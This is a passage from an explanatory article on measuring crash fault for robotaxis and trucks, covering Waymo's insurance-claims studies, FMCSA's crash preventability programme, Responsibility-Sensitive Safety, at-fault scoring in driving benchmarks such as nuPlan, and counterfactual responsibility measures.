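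In a state that divides blame by percentage, however, the rear driver can still claim part of their loss from the front driver, like the $3,000 in the earlier example of a needless stop. An injured passenger may claim against both drivers. So if a robotaxi brakes for no reason, its company could face some claims from the people who hit the car. But they would have to realise that the stop was needless, then argue against the usual presumption that the rear driver is at fault, while the company holds the recordings.

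Waymo (2024) calls liability claims "a proxy for at-fault collisions". On its data page, Waymo says it doesn't publish fault for each crash because fault is a legal determination, and it points readers to its claims research instead.

### Eleven claims in 25 million miles

Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), worked with Waymo on two comparisons. One covered 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix, and Waymo (2023) announced that there were no injury claims over that distance. There were 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers, at 0.78 per million miles compared with 3.26. Waymo had three such claims, and human drivers would have had about 12 over the same distance.

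The other comparison covered 25.3 million miles and added Los Angeles and Austin. Its human benchmark used more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. Swiss Re and Waymo also made a separate benchmark from cars of model years 2018 to 2021, many of which have driver assistance such as automatic emergency braking. The expected numbers in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

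| | Property damage claims | Injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 9 | 2 |
| Expected of all human drivers | about 75 | about 25 |
| Waymo's difference from all drivers | −88% | −92% |
| Expected of drivers of 2018–2021 cars | about 64 | about 20 |
| Waymo's difference from those drivers | −86% | −90% |

Waymo's cars are fairly new, so recent cars are the fairer comparison, but the choice hardly changes the results, and chance could change them more. A Poisson interval that treats the expected numbers of claims as exact puts the reduction between 77% and 95% for property damage claims and between 71% and 99% for injury claims.

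Swiss Re led the research, but it was not independent of Waymo. Three of the six people who wrote the 3.8-million-mile comparison also co-wrote Waymo's crash-rate papers. The results are also getting old. Waymo's data page, which runs through June 2026, cites no claims study after the 25.3-million-mile one, although the fleet has driven more than ten times as far.

Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, objected that the 3.8-million-mile comparison set Waymo's exact mileage against Swiss Re's estimate of how far its insured drivers went. If those drivers went further than estimated, their true claim rate was lower and Waymo's advantage smaller. The objection is fair, but they would have had to drive more than four times as far as estimated to erase the 76% reduction, and about eight times as far to erase the 88% reduction in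 the larger comparison.

The two groups may also have driven in different places. Swiss Re used claims from the zip codes where Waymo operates. But Jang (2026) points out in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* that insurers traditionally set prices on the assumption that people drive near where they live, whereas a robotaxi drives wherever its passengers want to go. This could raise or lower the result, though hardly by a factor of eight.

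### The case for using claims

Insurance claims largely avoid the problem of crashes that nobody reports to the police. A driver who would not call the police about a dented door may still file a claim for it, whether a person or a computer was driving the other car. By contrast, Waymo's comparison of injury crashes with police data depends on the 32% correction for unreported crashes. Any reporting bias in claims probably works against Waymo, since people may be more willing to claim against a company owned by Alphabet than against an individual driver.

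Claims also leave out most trivial contacts. Jang counted 648 reported crashes in 116 million miles of Waymo's driving, or 5.6 per million miles. Liability claims in the Swiss Re data were 0.43 per million miles, so there were roughly 13 reported crashes for every claim, though the two counts cover different periods. Some of the crashes without a claim were presumably too minor to claim for, and some were another driver's fault. The claim rate alone can't separate these, so it can't show how often other drivers hit the car hard enough to matter.

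The focus on fault helps a company's engineers because it singles out problems they can fix, such as software that turns across oncoming traffic, and leaves out crashes caused by other drivers looking at their phones. With only eleven claims, they can also study each one. The argument for focusing on fault is even stronger for an insurer, because liability is what it pays for. A robotaxi that is often hit costs its insurer little if the other drivers are liable.

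Leaving out so many crashes makes it harder to learn anything about a particular city. Jang's paper is about pricing, and it blends each city's own crash record with the average for all cities. In a simplified version of the model, the weight on the city's own record is

weight = (crashes × variance between cities) ÷ (crashes × variance between cities + 1)

where the variance is that of the logarithms of the cities' crash rates. Even with all 648 reported crashes, the four cities' records earned weights of only 0.12 to 0.46. With a thirteenth as many events, a weight of 0.46 would fall to about 0.06. An insurer with nothing but claims would have to charge almost the same price in every city.

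### Why 92% and 82% are not rival estimates

Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers, and 82% fewer injury crashes counted regardless of fault. The two figures measure different things, and a reduction in claims can occur alongside almost any change in crashes.

In a crash between two cars, usually one driver is liable and the other isn't. If human drivers are liable in half of their crashes, then

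change in all crashes = ½ × change in at-fault crashes + ½ × change in other crashes

| At-fault crashes | Other crashes | All crashes |
|---|---|---|
| −92% | −92% | −92% |
| −92% | −72% | −82% |
| −92% | no change | −46% |
| −92% | +92% | no change |

A study of liability claims would produce the same figure, 92%, for all four fleets. But the fleet in the bottom row crashes as often as the cars it replaced, because other drivers hit its cars nearly twice as often as they hit ordinary ones.

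Only the second row resembles Waymo. It suggests that crashes for which Waymo's cars were not liable also fell, by around 72%. The calculation is rough because the 82% covers ten times as many miles, many injuries never lead to a claim, and one crash can lead to several claims. It also doesn't apply to rear-end crashes alone, where Waymo's reduction is much smaller.

### Truckers against the crash count

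The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates American trucking and bus companies. It scores them in seven categories to decide which companies to investigate or warn. One category, the Crash Indicator, originally counted every crash in which somebody died, somebody needed immediate treatment away from the scene, or a vehicle needed a tow, regardless of who caused the crash.

This worked as a way of finding dangerous carriers. According to FMCSA's *Crash Weighting Analysis* (2015), carriers whose scores were bad enough to trigger action went on to have a crash rate 85% above the national average. But Oil and Energy Online's *FMCSA Remains Stubborn After Crash Data Study* describes "intense anger" in the industry. In *Crash Weighting Analysis Peer Review Comments* (Bergoffen, Faucette and colleagues, 2015), Sam Faucette, safety director of the trucking company Old Dominion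 Freight, argued that a crash shouldn't count against a carrier when "exposure is the only contributing factor", meaning that its truck was simply there.

FMCSA did its analysis in response to this complaint. Its reviewers collected 10,892 police reports, nearly all of them about fatal crashes, and looked for each crash's "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that made the crash unavoidable. They assigned it to the truck or bus, or its driver, in 36% of cases and to neither in 61%. In the remaining few per cent, they blamed the surroundings or couldn't decide.

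Trained people can evidently judge a truck's role in a crash fairly consistently. FMCSA's reviewers' conclusions matched those of an earlier, more detailed federal survey for 90% of the 277 trucks and buses that both covered. Robert Scopatz, an independent researcher who reviewed the analysis, thought this showed that people could make such judgments from police reports, though he noticed that the disagreements leaned towards blaming the truck driver.

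If six in ten crashes really have nothing to do with how a carrier's trucks behave, leaving them out makes careless carriers easier to detect. Suppose an average carrier has 10 crashes that are its fault and 20 that aren't, and a careless carrier of the same size has 15 and 20. The careless carrier has 50% more at-fault crashes but only 17% more crashes in total. Chance alone typically moves a count of 30 by about 5.5 (its square root) and a count of 10 by about 3.2, so the five extra crashes are harder to distinguish from chance in the total. FMCSA would need data from three times as much driving to detect the difference as reliably using all crashes.

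The best argument for fault-based measures depends on other drivers hitting every carrier's trucks equally often per mile. That may be nearly true of similar trucks with human drivers on similar routes, but it can't be assumed when the question is whether a new kind of vehicle causes other drivers to hit it more often.

### Does blame improve the forecast?

FMCSA tested the argument by scoring carriers on their crashes in 2009 and 2010, then following them from January 2011 to June 2012. It tried giving more weight to crashes that were the carrier's responsibility and less to those that weren't, and also tried leaving out crashes that weren't the carrier's responsibility. If accounting for blame helped predict crashes, the carriers with the worst new scores should have gone on to crash more often than those with the worst old scores.

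Leaving out crashes that were not the carrier's responsibility did little to help the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) identify carriers with high later crash rates. The later crash rate of the carriers it would have singled out changed by between −1.3% and +0.7%, depending on the method. When FMCSA repeated the test with fatal crashes only, leaving out those that were not the carrier's responsibility improved the forecast by 1.8% to 5.0%.

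The result for all crashes is weaker evidence against the truckers' position than it looks. FMCSA had determined responsibility for fewer than 20% of the crashes (about 25,000), and most of those were single-vehicle crashes it attributed to the carrier. Its reviewers had cleared the carrier in only 3,613 crashes, at most 3% of the total. Removing so few crashes could hardly have changed the scores much, even if fault is useful information.

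The test with fatal crashes was better in this respect, because FMCSA knew who was responsible in more than three-quarters of them. Its results slightly favoured the truckers, but it involved only about 4,500 crashes. Peter Savolainen, an engineer at Wayne State University who also reviewed the analysis, suspected that much of the improvement was due to the small sample.

Savolainen used FMCSA's figures to work out how often carriers crashed later, depending on what kind of crash they had already had.

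| Earlier crashes | Later crashes per 100 trucks |
|---|---|
| Carrier responsible | 5.255 |
| Carrier not found responsible | 5.205 |
| Some of each | 5.119 |
| None | 4.730 |

Carriers that had been responsible for a crash later had 11% more crashes per truck than carriers with no earlier crash, and carriers with only blameless crashes had 10% more. On these figures, a blameless crash predicts almost as large an increase in later crashes as one the carrier was responsible for.

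One explanation is that some carriers' drivers brake late, squeeze into gaps or park badly, and so have more crashes of every kind, including those blamed on the other driver. The other explanation is mileage, because a truck that drives 10% further every year gives other people 10% more chances to hit it every year. Savolainen pointed out that the rates are per truck, not per mile, and that carriers with no crashes are probably smaller and drive less. A 10% difference in mileage could explain the whole effect.

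Scopatz describes "not assigned" as covering every crash without a finding against the carrier, so the carrier may have been at fault in some of the crashes counted as blameless.

Comparing carriers with the same mileage per truck would help show whether mileage explains why blameless crashes predict later ones. If the link remained, driving style or the trucks themselves would be a likelier cause, although routes would matter too. If it disappeared, the truckers would have a good case for excluding blameless crashes from a forecast.

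Earlier research offers little evidence on whether a driver's role in past crashes predicts later ones better than a simple count of crashes. FMCSA's review of that research lists studies in which past crashes predicted later ones among truck drivers, among truck and car drivers in Ontario, and among older drivers in Québec, for whom past crashes were a better predictor than traffic convictions. A model of Kentucky drivers linked past at-fault crashes to future at-fault crashes, but neither it nor the other studies tested whether including the driver's role improved on the count.

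### How a truck crash becomes "not preventable"

FMCSA was reluctant to judge every crash. It estimated that doing so would cost $3.9 million to $11.2 million a year, and that a decision with an appeal might take longer than the two years for which a crash affects the score. But in *Crash Preventability Program* (2016) it asked for comments on a smaller scheme, and it then ran a two-year trial. The permanent programme began in May 2020, to address what FMCSA (2023) calls "industry concerns about all crashes being used".

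The rules now cover 21 types of crash, for crashes since 1 December 2024. The types listed in FMCSA's *Crash Preventability Determination Program (CPDP)* include trucks "struck in the rear by a motorist", trucks hit by drunk, distracted or sleeping drivers, and rare events such as a collision with a skydiver. A carrier can also submit any other type of crash if it has video of the crash.

The carrier or driver has to apply for a review and submit the police report. A decision takes 90 days on average. If FMCSA agrees that the crash was not preventable, it leaves the crash out of the carrier's Crash Indicator. Crashes that it finds preventable, or can't decide about, still count.

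Under FMCSA's *Crash Preventability Determination Program* (2024), a crash was preventable if a driver with normal judgement and foresight could have foreseen it and avoided it without risking another mishap. FMCSA stresses that its decisions don't establish legal fault, and the law bars their use in lawsuits for damages. This standard is better suited to measuring contribution than the presumption against the rear driver is. For example, a trucker who stops suddenly on a clear highway could have prevented the crash that follows, even if an insurer blames the driver behind.

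Applying the standard is harder, because the main evidence is the police report. In the 2015 analysis, the section on how the drivers contributed to the crash was blank in 82% of police reports, though the officer's written account sometimes included this information. A report of a rear-end crash may well record that a car hit a truck but not why the truck was stopping.

FMCSA also deems a crash preventable if the truck driver was not properly licensed or failed a drug test, even if the truck was waiting at a red light when another vehicle hit it. This rule is a reasonable way to deter carriers from using unqualified drivers, but it makes the label less useful for research because it has nothing to do with what caused the crash.

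Carriers submitted nearly 40,000 requests between May 2020 and December 2022, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. About 72.5% fitted one of the 16 crash types then eligible, and FMCSA found 96% of those, almost 28,000 crashes, not preventable. Carriers choose which crashes to submit and have no reason to submit those their drivers could have prevented, so this doesn't show that truckers are blameless in 96% of all such crashes.

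A carrier's score therefore depends partly on whether it asks FMCSA to review its crashes. A company whose office files these requests and a single trucker who doesn't file them can have identical crashes but different scores. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents small operators, asked FMCSA to review crashes without waiting for a request. FMCSA declined, partly because it has no direct access to police reports.

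The same association wanted non-preventable crashes removed from FMCSA's website as well as from the scores. FMCSA refused that too, and lists them in a separate table, because it thinks showing every crash gives the most complete picture of a carrier's safety.

That decision matters for anyone studying a type of truck. Suppose a truck's automatic emergency braking activates by mistake, as in the Daimler trucks that NHTSA has been investigating, and a car hits the truck from behind. The trucker could not have foreseen the braking, so the crash is probably not preventable, and it seems fair to leave it out of the carrier's score. But if FMCSA deleted every such crash from its public records, researchers would find it harder to discover that other drivers were hitting that model of truck unusually often.

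## Fault rules in driving software and simulators

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration sorts truck crashes by blame after they happen. Engineers can also build a blame rule into driving software, or into the simulator used to evaluate it, before the car reaches a public road. The software then tends to get better at avoiding the crashes that the rule counts, and most such rules don't count crashes in which the car is hit from behind.

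### A formula for never causing a crash

The best-known rule of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They point out that a car surrounded by others on a busy highway can do nothing to guarantee that none of them will hit it, so nobody can promise zero crashes. They aim instead for a car that will "never cause an accident".

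They also thought counting crashes was a hopeless way to prove safety. To show that its cars were a thousand times safer than human drivers, a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles, and start again whenever it changed the software. RSS instead offers a mathematical proof. It turns the "reasonable care" of negligence law into formulas that a computer can check.

For two cars travelling the same way in one lane, the safe following distance is

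d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_min) − v_f² / (2 × b_max)

or zero if that comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate by at most a during that time, and must then brake by at least b_min. The front car brakes by at most b_max. This is the earlier stopping-distance condition with one more pessimistic assumption, that the rear car is speeding up when the front car starts to brake.

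In the earlier example, both cars are travelling at 13.4 metres per second (30 miles an hour), the response time is 1.5 seconds, and the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². If the rear car might be accelerating at 2 m/s², the safe distance is 20.10 + 2.25 + 22.41 − 11.22, or about 33.5 metres. For a computer that responds in half a second, the safe distance is only 13 metres.

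When the gap is too small, the rear car must brake by at least b_min after its response time ends, until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the car ahead, as long as the car ahead doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, a program that checks proofs, to confirm the result for one car following another in a lane.

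### What the car in front has to do

The basic rule requires the front car to brake no harder than b_max, but allows it to brake that hard for a plastic bag or for no reason. In the example, a robotaxi that brakes at 8 m/s² is within the limit, and the driver who hits it from 16 metres behind was following much too closely. A fleet that routinely braked like this could satisfy the basic rule and still behave like the car in Koopman's thought experiment.

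Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give two reasons for putting the duty on the car behind. The first is common sense: "if someone hits you from behind it is not your fault". They make exceptions for a car that rolls backwards down a hill or reverses suddenly into a parking space. The second is mathematical. RSS calculates limits for each pair of cars separately and then applies the strictest. If a car also had to speed up for someone approaching fast from behind, that could conflict with its duty to brake for the car ahead. Resolving that conflict would require analysing all the cars together, which takes more computing and a different kind of proof. The duty therefore falls on the rear car partly because that makes the proof easier. This is a sound engineering reason, but it is unrelated to how often people get hit.

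RSS has another rule that comes closer to measuring a driver's contribution to a crash. It requires drivers to avoid a crash if they can do so without causing another. In the formal version, this duty begins once the other car has failed to respond properly. Read strictly, the rule would cover some needless stops, because a robotaxi with a tailgater behind it and an empty road ahead could avoid the crash by not braking. It captures less of the contribution of a driver who keeps a safe distance but is looking at the radio. That driver breaks no rule until the 1.5 seconds allowed for a response have passed, and by then a car braking from 30 miles an hour at 8 m/s² has almost stopped.

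A higher b_max makes followers leave more room, and an infinite one would make them treat every moving car ahead as if it were parked. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to pick a reasonable value. But b_max also limits how hard the front car may brake, so a regulator who raised it to make followers more careful would also permit harder braking.

### Objections to RSS, and its place in regulation

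Few people dispute that a car can't avoid every crash that others might cause, and *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) agrees that trying to would be pointless. *Vision Zero* (2019), a later defence of RSS, promises safety "when all agents comply", but other drivers may not. With the numbers above, a person who follows at the usual two seconds, or 26.8 metres, is already too close under RSS. So in mixed traffic, the proof protects the car ahead of the robotaxi much better than it protects the robotaxi from the car behind.

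George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, object that RSS doesn't explicitly consider causality. Under RSS, a driver is responsible for departing from the proper response, but this doesn't establish that the departure caused the crash.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues came close to this problem when they argued against simulators. They imagined new software that very occasionally does something weird, which confuses human drivers and leads to a crash that the simulator would never show. A sudden stop on a clear road is one example. If the car brakes no harder than b_max, the basic RSS rule would assign fault for the crash to the driver behind.

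Under UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane-keeping, the test is instead whether a careful and competent human driver would have avoided the crash. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, built a simulator on this idea, in which other vehicles drive so as to provoke crashes that such a driver could have avoided. They used RSS only as a cross-check. The driver model prescribed by the regulation would have avoided 88.7% of the crashes, a Japanese model 79.7% and RSS 97.1%. Under all three, 73.8% were avoidable. Engineers can therefore reach different verdicts on the same crash, depending on how quickly and how hard they think a careful driver brakes.

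### The at-fault rule in nuPlan

Fault also affects how researchers grade driving software. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, a widely used benchmark based on 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Its simulator replaces the human driver with the software for a short stretch of a recorded trip and scores the software.

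An at-fault collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian reduces the score for that trip to zero. The software is at fault if its car hits something stopped or in front of it, or hits a vehicle in the next lane while changing lanes. The score does not drop if another vehicle hits the car from behind or while it is stopped.

The rest of the score is a weighted average of keeping enough time to a possible collision (weight 5), progress along the route (5), obeying the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). The collision-time measure excludes vehicles behind. Only the comfort measure, which makes up an eighth of that average, discourages hard braking itself.

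Newer benchmarks have copied the rule. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, May 2026) introduced BehaviorBench, which sets exact thresholds. A car moving slower than 0.1 metres per second counts as stopped and is never at fault. If another vehicle hits a moving car from behind, the car that was hit is at fault only if it was changing lanes, defined as overlapping two lanes and drifting sideways by more than 0.3 metres. Contact with a pedestrian or cyclist is always the car's fault. *nuReasoning* (2026) also treats a car as not at fault if it is stopped or struck from behind.

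BehaviorBench's overall score is stricter than its at-fault rate. Any collision ends the run, and software that hasn't yet reached its goal scores zero, even if it wasn't at fault.

### Two programs with the same score

Suppose two driving programs each complete 100 nuPlan trips and get full marks, except that each fails on comfort in ten trips. Program A fails because it accelerates too sharply from traffic lights. Program B fails because it brakes too sharply, and each time the car behind runs into it. On each of those ten trips, both programs get 14 of 16 points, or 87.5%.

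| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Trips with full marks | 90 | 90 |
| Trips with a comfort failure | 10 | 10 |
| Hits from behind | 0 | 10 |
| nuPlan score | 98.75 | 98.75 |
| Score if any collision counted as zero | 98.75 | 90.00 |

A researcher choosing between them by score would have to toss a coin.

Driving software can also use the scoring rule to choose its path. *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes PDM-Closed, a planner in the system that won nuPlan's 2023 competition. It generates 15 possible paths, scores each with a close copy of nuPlan's scoring, including the at-fault rule, and drives the best one. If even that path seems likely to end in a collision within two seconds, it makes an emergency stop. A truck close behind does not make the scoring favor a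 gentler stop.

### Why simulators excuse the car in front

According to Dauner and colleagues, nuPlan penalises only at-fault collisions because most of the surrounding vehicles can't react. In its simplest mode, the other vehicles repeat what they did in the recording. If the human driver was doing 30 miles an hour and the software does 25, a recorded car 16 metres behind will drive into it after about seven seconds. Counting those collisions would unfairly penalise software for driving slightly slower than the human driver did in the recording.

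nuPlan also has a mode in which other cars do react. They follow the *Intelligent Driver Model*, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and how fast that gap is closing. These drivers have the opposite fault. The basic formula has no reaction time in it, and its drivers never look at a phone. Distelzweig and colleagues call them "predictable, cooperative, and uniform". The recorded cars would hit the software far too often and these would probably hit it too rarely, so neither mode gives a believable struck rate.

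Even the rate of at-fault collisions depends heavily on the simulated traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues trained driving software among copies of itself. The software almost never caused a collision with those copies, but its at-fault collision rate was about ten times as high among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model.

If simulated following vehicles behaved more realistically, there would be less reason to leave out hits from behind, but the scoring may not change. *nuPlan-R* (2025) tests software among reactive vehicles, but the two measures it adds are both built from nuPlan's existing scores. By contrast, *CrashDojo* (2026), which deliberately generates dangerous traffic, shows that a simulator can count contact with any vehicle. In its tests, PDM-Closed touched another vehicle in 39 to 59 of 100 nuPlan runs, depending on how the traffic was generated. Those runs were designed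 to produce crashes, so the numbers don't predict performance on ordinary roads.

### Waymo's reconstructed crashes

Testing how software responds to other people's mistakes is another way to avoid relying on fault. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) did this in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, using real crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The study started with 72 fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017, of which 20 involved a pedestrian or cyclist, according to Claims Journal (2021). The researchers reconstructed the crashes that a Waymo car could have been in, then simulated each one with Waymo's software in place of one of the human drivers.

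Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) covers 91 simulations, 52 with the software as the initiator and 39 with it as the responder. The software avoided all 52 crashes as the initiator, by actions such as stopping at red lights. As the responder, it avoided 32 of 39 (82%), and 9to5Google reports that it did so without hard braking or urgent swerving. The only crashes it neither avoided nor made less severe were those in which another vehicle struck the one it was driving from behind.

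The 39 responder simulations are better evidence of what the software adds, because a careful human could also have avoided starting the other crashes.

But the method can only remove crashes from the original set. Those crashes all happened to human drivers, so they don't include new kinds, such as a crash that follows a robotaxi's needless stop. The results therefore can't show the net effect of putting these cars on the road. Waymo also ran its own software in its own simulator.

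Waymo later tested a model of an attentive human, called NIEON, in the responder crashes. NIEON represents an unimpaired driver who is always watching the conflict, which is a tougher comparison than the average driver. However, Waymo left out crashes in which a vehicle was struck from behind, treating them as unavoidable. The model also behaves exactly like Waymo's software until the conflict begins, so the comparison isolates last-second reactions. But if the software has just stopped in an odd place, the model has stopped there too, and the comparison can't show that a person would have been somewhere else.

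### Measuring contribution with simulated alternatives

Researchers measure contribution directly by asking what would have happened if one party had acted differently. *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Vehicles to Simplify Temporal System Construction* (Howard and Kunze, 2024) uses the legal "but-for" test. In its example, one car overtakes while an oncoming car accelerates, and they collide. The crash would not have happened without both actions, so both drivers caused it, and dividing the blame is left to the law.

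A test like this can reverse the usual presumption that the rear driver is at fault in a rear-end crash. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) describes a car driver who brakes at a yellow light with a heavy lorry behind. The lorry can't stop in time whatever its driver does, but the car's driver could have prevented the crash by carrying on. Only the car's driver is responsible by the article's definition. This result depends on starting the analysis at the yellow light, because ten seconds earlier the lorry driver could have dropped back.

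George and colleagues measure responsibility by degree, according to how far one party's action reduces another's options. Their method has four steps:

1. Simulate a short period in which each party keeps to one acceleration. Divide all the accelerations open to the affected party into small groups, and keep the groups that don't lead to a collision.
2. Add up the size of what remains. Call this V_actual.
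3. Replace the other party's action with the one normally expected of them, such as carrying on at the same speed, and repeat the calculation. Call this V_expected.
4. Calculate responsibility = (V_expected − V_actual) ÷ V_expected, and limit the result to between −1 and 1.

(The published formula also adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) A score of 0 means that the action left the other party as many options as expected, 1 means that it left none, and a negative score means that it left more than expected.

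The stopping-distance example is a simplified version of this, with no steering. The driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and can then brake at any rate up to 6 m/s². If the robotaxi ahead had continued at 30 miles an hour, every rate in that range would have been safe.

| Robotaxi's braking | Gap behind | Follower's safe braking | Robotaxi's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 16 metres | 4.9 to 6 m/s² | 0.82 |
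| 8 m/s² | 16 metres | none | 1.00 |
| 8 m/s² | 26.8 metres | 5.0 to 6 m/s² | 0.83 |

In the middle row, the driver would usually be legally at fault. In the other two, a driver who braked at 6 m/s² would not crash, so there would be no fault to assign. The responsibility score reflects the robotaxi's hard stop, and it also falls when the driver leaves more room. But the score isn't a probability of crashing, since the robotaxi scores 0.82 in the first row even though a driver who brakes at 6 m/s² stops safely.

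The score depends on which action is expected. If a child is in the road, the expected action is to brake hard, so a robotaxi that does so scores 0 even if the car behind hits it. That score is right if the stop was justified, but someone has to decide which stops are justified. George and colleagues suggest that RSS could supply the expected action for cars. If the expected action were poorly chosen, the method would again assign blame that doesn't match cause. They demonstrate the method on simple invented encounters, with vehicles that have no orientation, so it is still some way from judging a real crash.

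Measures like this could replace fault as a training target. *CARGO* (November 2026) trains groups of simulated cars to drive cooperatively. It defines an agent's responsibility as the risk, to itself or others, that a safer action would have avoided. Under that definition, needless braking counts against the car in front whenever it makes a crash more likely. The training still needs simulated drivers who follow too closely and react late about as often as real ones do, because practising only in front of perfect followers would not teach the software to brake gently.
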